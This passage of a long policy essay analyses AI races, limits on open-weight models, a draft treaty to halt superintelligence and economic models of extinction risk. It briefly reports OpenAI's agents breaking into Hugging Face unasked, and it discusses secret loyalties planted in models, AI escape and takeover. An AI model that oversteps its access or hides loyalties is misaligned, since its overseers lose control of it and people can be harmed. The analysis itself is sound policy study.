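The danger rises in every column as teams are added, and it also rises as teams know more. A team that knows it is ahead can race a little less, but one that knows it is behind will cut safety to catch up. In this example, with three teams that each know their own capability, making every team's capability public raises the risk from 50% to 53%. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The added risk would be small enough to accept if the published scores made an agreement possible.

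In this example, when each team knows only its own capability, blocking the third team lowers the risk from 50% to 33%. Keeping all three teams but halving their enmity, or how much they care about who wins, lowers it further, to 25%. Companies might care less about who wins if they shared the profits or trusted each other to use the technology well.

Even in this model, having fewer rivals doesn't always make the race safer. When enmity is very low, adding a team can reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more care without falling behind. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39% to 37.5%.

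The effect on risk also depends on which team the government blocks. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, all of them know this, and e = 1. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, 0.3, so the risk is 70%. Blocking the second team would double that lead to 0.6 and lower the risk to 40%, while blocking the third would change nothing.

Blocking Chinese open-weight developers may do little to calm the American race. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and GLM-5.3 was further behind than that on Epoch AI's cyber index. Blocking such a follower might prevent a lot of misuse, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still mostly be racing each other. In Gan's model, however, followers have more influence, because a third company makes the first two speed up.

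Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything and that all teams choose their safety levels in the same way. Real companies differ, so blocking an unusually careful company could make the race more dangerous. The leading companies also don't behave as if enmity were at its maximum. Both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work on new models in 2026, and OpenAI's leaders wrote that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief.

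### Higher prices and less choice

Restrictions cost customers money when they keep a cheaper model off the market. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that open models typically had about 90% of the best closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of use. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good.

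The $25 billion is money customers could have saved but didn't, so it indicates what a ban might cost them later, as more of them switch, not what it would have cost them that year. Chinese open-weight models have since become much more popular, so customers may now be getting some of these savings.

Much of a price difference is also a transfer between customers and companies. Suppose ten customers value a job at $1, $2 and so on up to $10, and each job costs $1 to run. At a price of $2, nine of them buy. If a restriction lets the seller charge $6, only five do.

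| | Price of $2 | Price of $6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' gain | $36 | $10 | −$26 |
| Seller's profit | $9 | $25 | +$16 |
| Total | $45 | $35 | −$10 |

Customers lose $26, but $16 of that goes to the seller. The other $10 is the value of the jobs that four customers no longer buy. If we value a dollar the same whoever has it, we should count only the $10 as a cost. Someone who thinks AI companies are already too rich may want to count more.

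A block on systems above a dangerous capability threshold would also leave cheaper, weaker models on sale, which are good enough for most routine work. If a tenth of the savings depended on models above the threshold, customers would lose about $2.5 billion a year at 2025 levels. The first downloadable model at Mythos Preview's level would do about $36 billion more harm a year than GLM-5.2, based on figures from Anterola and colleagues. On those rough numbers, it would be worth blocking the first such model. Because GLM-5.3 is already public, the case for blocking the next one is much weaker, though the next one would also save customers less.

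Prices don't reflect the value of having another supplier. When the government ordered Fable 5 off the market in June, its users could turn to other companies' models. If only two companies sold models that strong and a fault or government order took one company's model offline, its customers would all have to turn to the other company, which might not have enough computing power to serve them. Neither company would have much reason to accommodate a customer whose harmless work its filters kept blocking.

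### Fewer outside researchers

Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. People outside Z.ai quickly found how easily GLM-5.3's safeguards failed and how much it relied on memorized code. To learn as much about a closed model, they would have needed its developer's cooperation.

Amodei's main reason for slowing down is to gain time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. If only a few companies can study the strongest ones, that time will produce less research than it could. Embedded evaluators would help, since they could see training methods and internal incidents that even an open-weight release doesn't reveal. But they would be a small group, and a company might choose evaluators it expects to be lenient.

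Researchers don't need public weights for all of this work. Companies could give universities secure access to a model's internals and let them publish their findings without approval. This would carry some risk of theft, but it would be far less risky than releasing the weights. Older open-weight models are enough for many experiments, though perhaps not for those on deception or loss of control, where the newest models may behave differently.

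### Power in a few hands

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself, or chooses who may use it, gains power over everyone else. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this "a new form of power". It says private control of that power is uncomfortable, but that letting a government force a company to sell to its competitors also has drawbacks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed help from soldiers, officials and other workers, who could stop it if enough of them refused. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove this protection. The paper gives three ways this might happen. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone inside a developer might give its models a secret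 loyalty that goes undetected as other organisations, including the military, come to rely on them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Blocking further systems makes exclusive access more likely, and internal use increases that likelihood further. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several parts of government and society so that they can check one another. They also want rules against AI helping with coups, and audits for secret loyalties. None of this requires open weights, because a legislature or a court could have access to a strong closed model without everyone being able to download it.

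The number of holders therefore affects two dangers in opposite directions. Suppose each holder adds a risk r of a catastrophic accident, and the risk that someone seizes power is q divided by the number of holders, n. The total is roughly:

rn + q/n

The total is lowest when n is the square root of q/r. With invented values of r = 1% and q = 9%, the best number is three:

| Holders | Accident | Seizure of power | Total |
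|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9% | 10.9% |

Nobody knows the real values, and the risk of a seizure may not fall so neatly as holders are added, because ten holders are also ten groups that might attempt one. But the example shows why someone could reasonably oppose both a monopoly and free access. It also suggests that better safeguards are a reason to allow more holders. If safeguards cut r to a quarter of a percent, the best number would rise to six.

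### The suspicion of self-interest

Leading AI companies would profit from many of the restrictions they recommend. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated international slowdown or pause while both it and OpenAI were preparing to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts the companies' warnings with their new models and promotions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

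The most direct dispute came after Anthropic's AI safety bill leaked in the autumn and provoked a backlash. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, Constantin reports. He cited biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, as well as the decision to hold back the Mythos models. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

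Past sacrifices are some evidence of good intentions, but they don't show whether a particular law would be good. Looking at whom the law would restrict is more useful. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't working on the most advanced models. In the November essay, he says that states should be free to pass stronger laws than the federal government in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. The essay appeared six weeks after Calvin's criticism, so it may partly be a response to critics.

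Other parts of Anthropic's position fit its commercial interests better. Export controls and measures against distillation weaken Chinese developers, which offer some of the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic's models, including free ones. Both policies may still be good, but Anthropic's support for them is weaker evidence than its support for embedded evaluators, who could find faults in its own work.

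Even sincere companies can harm their customers by agreeing to slow down together. Competition law usually stops rivals from jointly limiting what they produce, because that raises prices. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A government could allow companies to agree on safety tests and waiting periods but forbid agreements on prices or customers. It could also let any developer that passed the same tests enter the market.

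Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability but rejects Anthropic's underlying strategy, which is to stay near the front in the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are too low to justify that. On this view, a company can be sincere about safety and still make the race worse by taking part.

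## A treaty to stop everyone

The slowdowns that company leaders proposed in 2026 would begin with a few companies or one country. Some researchers want a treaty that stops developers everywhere, because they fear a system that could escape human control or build another that could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three ways such an escape might end: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future, even if they go on living in comfort.

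*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would forbid anyone from building it until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

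### What the draft would ban

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the computation used in training, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
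| Over 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Over 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further.

Governments would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

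A limit on computation stops working if researchers learn to train more capable AI with less computation. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and some of them might do banned work elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with such a ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover.

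The draft has broad exemptions. Companies could go on selling existing models, and scientists could develop AI for particular uses such as discovering new medicines. The treaty's technical body could also approve training runs that exceed the limit if they are for medical technology, self-driving cars or safety tests.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. Members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against a country that broke the rules. They could go on to sabotage computers, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes, even against countries that had never signed. A surprise inspection would need the agreement of both leading powers, so either could refuse an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its spies.

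### Why act before the danger exists

Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that other industries take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. They would set the limit low because developers might otherwise cross a dangerous threshold without knowing it. Delay would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres.

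The draft builds on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that to justify a treaty, someone who accepts the book's account of the danger must still show that a treaty is the best remedy and that it is needed now. The book argues these two points much less fully than it argues for the danger.

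Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, makes the best case for urgency. *The Closing Window* examines what could leave governments unable to stop AI development even if they all wanted to. Barnett calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it can do catastrophic harm itself or substantially help build a system that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. He identifies 15 developments that would make a halt harder and judges whether governments could undo them.

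| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one that can sustain itself without people, better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less computation |
| Difficult | Losing track of old or new chips, training across many small sites, failure of research limits, society's dependence on AI, a world with more rival powers |
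| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors, lobbying by AI companies, refusal to accept inspections, weak enforcement |

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of these, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that any such point is near.

By this definition, someone may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, although it based this on what it expected from future models. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Barnett considers existing systems safe enough to keep running, and the draft lets people use them because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance AI research much. That is harder to believe of the models of December 2026. A government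 that wanted to sign now would first have to decide whether the draft's main exemption was still safe.

### Once a dangerous model exists

A ban on training does nothing about a model that already exists. Its owner could promise to delete it, but Barnett argues that rival governments could not confirm the deletion. Training leaves copies of the model on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so the owner could easily hide a copy on a portable drive.

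Governments would therefore have to control the hardware that could run the model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The draft would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring. Together, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. To stop a thief from using the model, inspectors would have to watch much smaller machines and check either which models they run or what work the models do.

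Large data centres would still matter, because 16 chips can run only a small number of copies. Anyone who wanted thousands of copies to work on AI research would need far more chips, in buildings that inspectors could find. A late treaty could slow the first system's progress towards a stronger successor and stop other developers from training their own systems. How much that is worth depends on how the first system changes the danger from later ones.

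### If the first system decides the outcome

Some people expect the first superintelligent system to settle matters permanently. If it is unsafe, it kills everyone, and if it is safe, it prevents anyone from building an unsafe one. In the earlier example built on this assumption, each developer had an 80% chance of reaching a deadly level of capability and a 10% chance of aligning its system with human intentions, and the third developer added less than three percentage points to the risk. With n developers:

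risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The chance that nobody reaches the deadly level is 0.2ⁿ, which is only 4% with two developers.

The third developer adds so little because at least one of the other two is almost certain to produce a superintelligence. If each developer had only a 10% chance of reaching the deadly level, the risk would be 9% with one, 17.1% with two and 24.4% with three. The third would add 7.3 percentage points, about four fifths as much as the first. People who doubt that superintelligence is near therefore have more reason to block an extra developer, at least in proportion to the total risk.

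The argument also relies on someone stopping everyone else from building an unsafe system once a safe one arrives. The example assumes that the safe system or its owner will do this. A government that finds this plausible should ask who would give a private company the authority to do it.

A system that could escape human control may still be much too weak to stop all its rivals. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but this did not stop their rivals. Several more developers could cross the threshold after the first system that might escape is built and before any system could decide everyone's future.

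### If every system is another chance of disaster

The opposite assumption is that no system can prevent the others from going wrong. Each developer then adds its own risk, as in the calculations for systems that fail independently. The table compares the two assumptions, with the chance of reaching the deadly level still at 80%.

| Developers | 10% aligned, first decides | 10% aligned, separate risks | 90% aligned, first decides | 90% aligned, separate risks |
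|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72% | 8% | 8% |
| Two | 86.4% | 92.2% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Three | 89.3% | 97.8% | 9.9% | 22.1% |

If alignment usually fails, the third developer adds little risk, whether the first system decides the outcome or each system poses a separate risk. If alignment usually works, the third developer adds 0.3 percentage points of risk when the first system decides the outcome and 6.8 points when the risks are separate. Once a first system has arrived and proved safe, blocking the next developer removes an 8% risk if the risks are separate and no risk if the first system decides the outcome.

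The value of a pause between rival countries also depends on whether the danger ends when the first of them finishes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both race at full speed and 7% when both pause for 24 months. If the follower's programme instead continues until it also finishes, the chance after the same pause is 79%, partly because the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

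These figures are illustrations built on a published scenario, but the difference between them matters. If each programme is dangerous on its own, a pause that ends when the leader is ready may achieve almost nothing. The treaty would also have to keep holding back the follower or make its programme safer.

### If one system can guard against another

Blocking further systems could also remove a defence. Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A safe system might also detect and stop an unsafe one, or several systems might restrain one another.

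A simple calculation shows how good such a defence would have to be. Suppose each of two systems has an independent chance p of going wrong. If only one does, the other stops it from causing a catastrophe with probability d. The risk from having both is:

p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − d)

The total risk is p², the chance that both systems go wrong, plus the chance that exactly one goes wrong and the other fails to stop it. This is lower than p, the risk from a single system, only when d, the chance that one system stops a disaster caused by the other, is above one half. If p is 10%, a second system that stops 30% of disasters raises the risk to 13.6%, while one that stops 70% lowers it to 6.4%.

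A second system therefore makes people safer only if each would stop the other more than half the time. Two systems with the same flaw would protect people less, since they could fail together or even cooperate. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be this reliable, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first, as the slow repair of open-source software in 2026 showed.

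It also matters which developer the government blocks. Suppose the third developer in the original example had a 50% chance of aligning its system, compared with 10% for each of the others, and that the first system finished decides the outcome. Adding this developer would lower the total risk from 86.4% to 76.1%, because it might finish first. A rule that blocks only latecomers could therefore block the safest developer. A treaty that stops everyone avoids this mistake, as long as everyone obeys it.

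### How long a pause could last

Gan finds that a pause can become harder to keep even when nobody cheats. Both countries continue to accumulate computing power, so a country that later breaks the agreement in secret can advance faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though its best model would not have improved.

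In Gan's example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If the other side catches the cheat in time, both go back to racing, which is worth 1. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught, q, is high enough:

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + q

This requires q to be at least 32%. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep q that high. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs each country more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Halving the price of monitoring would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Gan invented these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts.

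Cheating gets easier over time as computing power grows. The draft partly addresses this by letting the two leading powers limit the production of AI chips, which would slow that growth. It would also leave fewer chips for running the models that people may still use.

Better algorithms would also shorten the pause. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years the limit would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Barnett cites estimates of threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly fall. A long halt therefore requires the research ban, and each discovery made despite it would force governments to tighten the other rules.

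A treaty also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke suggests a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems, but leave the details open.

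They also disagree about how easily a member should be able to leave. The draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, about the time the fastest large data centre took to build, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. An easier exit might persuade more governments to join, but it would make the halt less secure.

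### What a halt would cost

If the draft had taken effect when it appeared, developers almost certainly could not have trained Claude Mythos or GLM-5.3. Attackers would not have GLM-5.3, but Mozilla could not have used Mythos to find the 271 flaws it found in Firefox. Companies could still sell existing models and drug researchers could still build specialised ones, so the main loss would be whatever stronger general models could add to medicine and economic growth. If those models raised yearly growth from 3% to 5%, a ten-year halt would leave the economy about 17% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

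The surveillance would be extensive. For any training run above 10²² operations, inspectors could examine all the code and data, and data centres might have cameras and power meters that report to foreign governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. They think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence if there were no treaty. That is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but otherwise people would give up privacy and get little in return.

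Enforcement could also start a war. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for attacking a dangerous programme. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be far more dangerous. Under the draft, members agree not to treat a proportionate strike as a provocation, but this would not bind a country that never signed.

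Secret projects are probably the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping people from acquiring uncontrolled computing power, finding any that already exists, and preventing controlled computing power from escaping. Keeping new chips under control is fairly manageable because few factories make them. Finding uncontrolled computing power that already exists is much harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

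A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could complete an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, and Scher and colleagues expect smaller clusters to be quite difficult to find. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster 32 years. 10,000 chips could do it in four months, but intelligence agencies can probably locate a site that large. The draft treaty would therefore be much better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing its own limit, though better algorithms could eventually make small runs dangerous too.

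### Preparing to act later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before deciding whether they need to. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that it will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation and avoid rules that slow innovation.

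Their proposals are mostly about information and staff. Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government, and independent auditors would later check both. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. The government would expand its own testing of models, write voluntary security standards to protect weights from theft, and hire more experts, perhaps including a reserve it could call on in an emergency. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

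Much of this preparation would take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The June order against Anthropic shows why preparation could help, since officials relied on export law poorly suited to the job. But Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

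They reject a treaty against advanced AI as bad policy and, for now, politically unrealistic. One of their arguments against strict rules is that authoritarian countries would continue the research if democracies restricted it. This is a serious objection to a halt by democracies alone, but the draft treaty depends on China's participation. Their doubt that such a treaty could pass is harder to answer, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist.

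The choice between a halt now and preparation for one later depends on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Suppose a halt costs B and prevents a catastrophe that would cost C. There is a probability q that the halt will prove necessary, and a probability w that a government which waits will notice in time and still be able to impose it. Waiting is cheaper on average if:

q[wB + (1 − w)C] < B

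If q is 20% and w is 70%, waiting is better unless the catastrophe would be more than about 14 times as bad as the halt. If preparation raises w to 95%, that figure rises to 81. People who think extinction is thousands of times worse than a halt would still want to stop immediately, unless they thought q was tiny or w was almost 100%.

The calculation assumes that a halt works whenever a government imposes it in time. The measures Winter and Bullock propose are not enough to ensure this, because they would help a government recognise a dangerous model at home but do little to help it find one being trained in secret abroad. Barnett also proposes that governments locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, restrict exports of chip-making equipment, and begin exchanging information with China. Cloud companies could still rent computing power to small customers, so most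 people would lose little. These steps would raise w for a halt on training, but they would help much less once people could download a dangerous model and run it on a few chips.

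## Three calculations of what lower extinction risk is worth

To compare extinction with the cost of a halt, economists need to put a monetary value on lives. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is how much people would pay, per death avoided, for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mainly estimate this value from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

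Suppose that blocking AI costs 1% of a world output of $120 trillion, and that the lives of the world's 8.2 billion people are worth $2.5 million each. The block costs $1.2 trillion and extinction would cost $20,500 trillion. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

1.2 / 20,500 = 0.00006, or about 0.006 percentage points

The $2.5 million is lower than the American figure of $10 million because most people have less money to spend on safety. Scaling the American figure down in proportion to average income gives about $1.7 million and a break-even of 0.009 points, while valuing every life at $10 million gives a break-even of 0.0015 points. These reductions in risk are all tiny and close in size to the risks in the surveys and wage studies, so the method is fairly reliable here. It is less reliable for large risks, because someone with $100,000 can't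 pay $500,000 to avoid a 5% chance of death.

This estimate treats the cost of a block as a fixed share of one year's output. The published calculations differ mainly in whether they assume people would lose public money, economic growth, or years of life by going without AI.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley apply the method that governments use for road safety to events that would kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

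They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation has four steps:

- A catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
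- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations are not counted. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost, assuming $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

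The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems a modest claim, but most of the money would go to biological defences, at most $10 billion would go to AI, and none would pay for blocking an AI system.

Their method can still give the reduction in risk that would justify a block's cost. At $85,000 per person, American output is about $28 trillion a year, so giving up 1% of it for ten years would cost $2.8 trillion. On the cautious assumptions, the block would have to lower the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.43 percentage points. With $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it would have to lower the risk by 0.17 points. These figures are far above 0.006 mostly because the cost lasts for ten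 years instead of one.

### Why great wealth may not justify much risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model, using AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10% a year, compared with the usual 2% in the United States, and tries annual extinction risks, δ, of 1% and 2%.

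A person who consumes c has well-being of:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Death counts as zero well-being, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never exceed ū.

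Jones chooses ū to match the value Americans put on their lives. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, then ū is 7 and well-being today is 6. Infinite wealth would raise well-being only to 7, so accepting a large chance of losing 6 to gain at most 1 makes little sense.

Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and less to gain. With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so the value has to rise from 6 to 10. When γ is 1, the value is 6 + ln c, and consumption must grow 55-fold to reach 10. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, and consumption must grow by only 57%.

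| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, then g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. When γ is 1, doubling δ, a risk that nobody can measure, changes the best policy from using the AI for 40 years to not using it.

In a second version, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or wealth immediately becomes infinite. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

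| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference in this model because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and services should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure most diseases.

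Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the first is much worse because it could end humanity, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests. The model also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait.

### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build the AI anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's annual output per person.

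In the model, spending x lowers the risk of extinction like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and αN measures how well spending works. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years. Money can remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Over 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the recommended share averages 8.1%, although a third of the combinations recommend spending nothing.

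These shares look too high on the draft's own figures. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's income, but paying 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The model seems to compare the benefit with only one of the ten years of payments. If all ten are counted, spending the first 1% of GDP a year lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is worth 4% of a year's income but costs 10%. The main example would then justify no spending. Spending would be justified only if the starting risk were above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP could remove more than four fifths of the removable risk.

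The same caution applies to blocking. Even if people value survival enormously, that doesn't justify an expensive measure that barely changes their chance of surviving.

### When delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligent AI could cure ageing and disease, building it a year sooner would save most of those people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

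The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If success adds only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk is 33.3%.

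Waiting may be better than either choice, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best delay is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

At that point, people's gain from a little more safety work equals their loss from ordinary deaths in the meantime. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

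| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't have to wait long.

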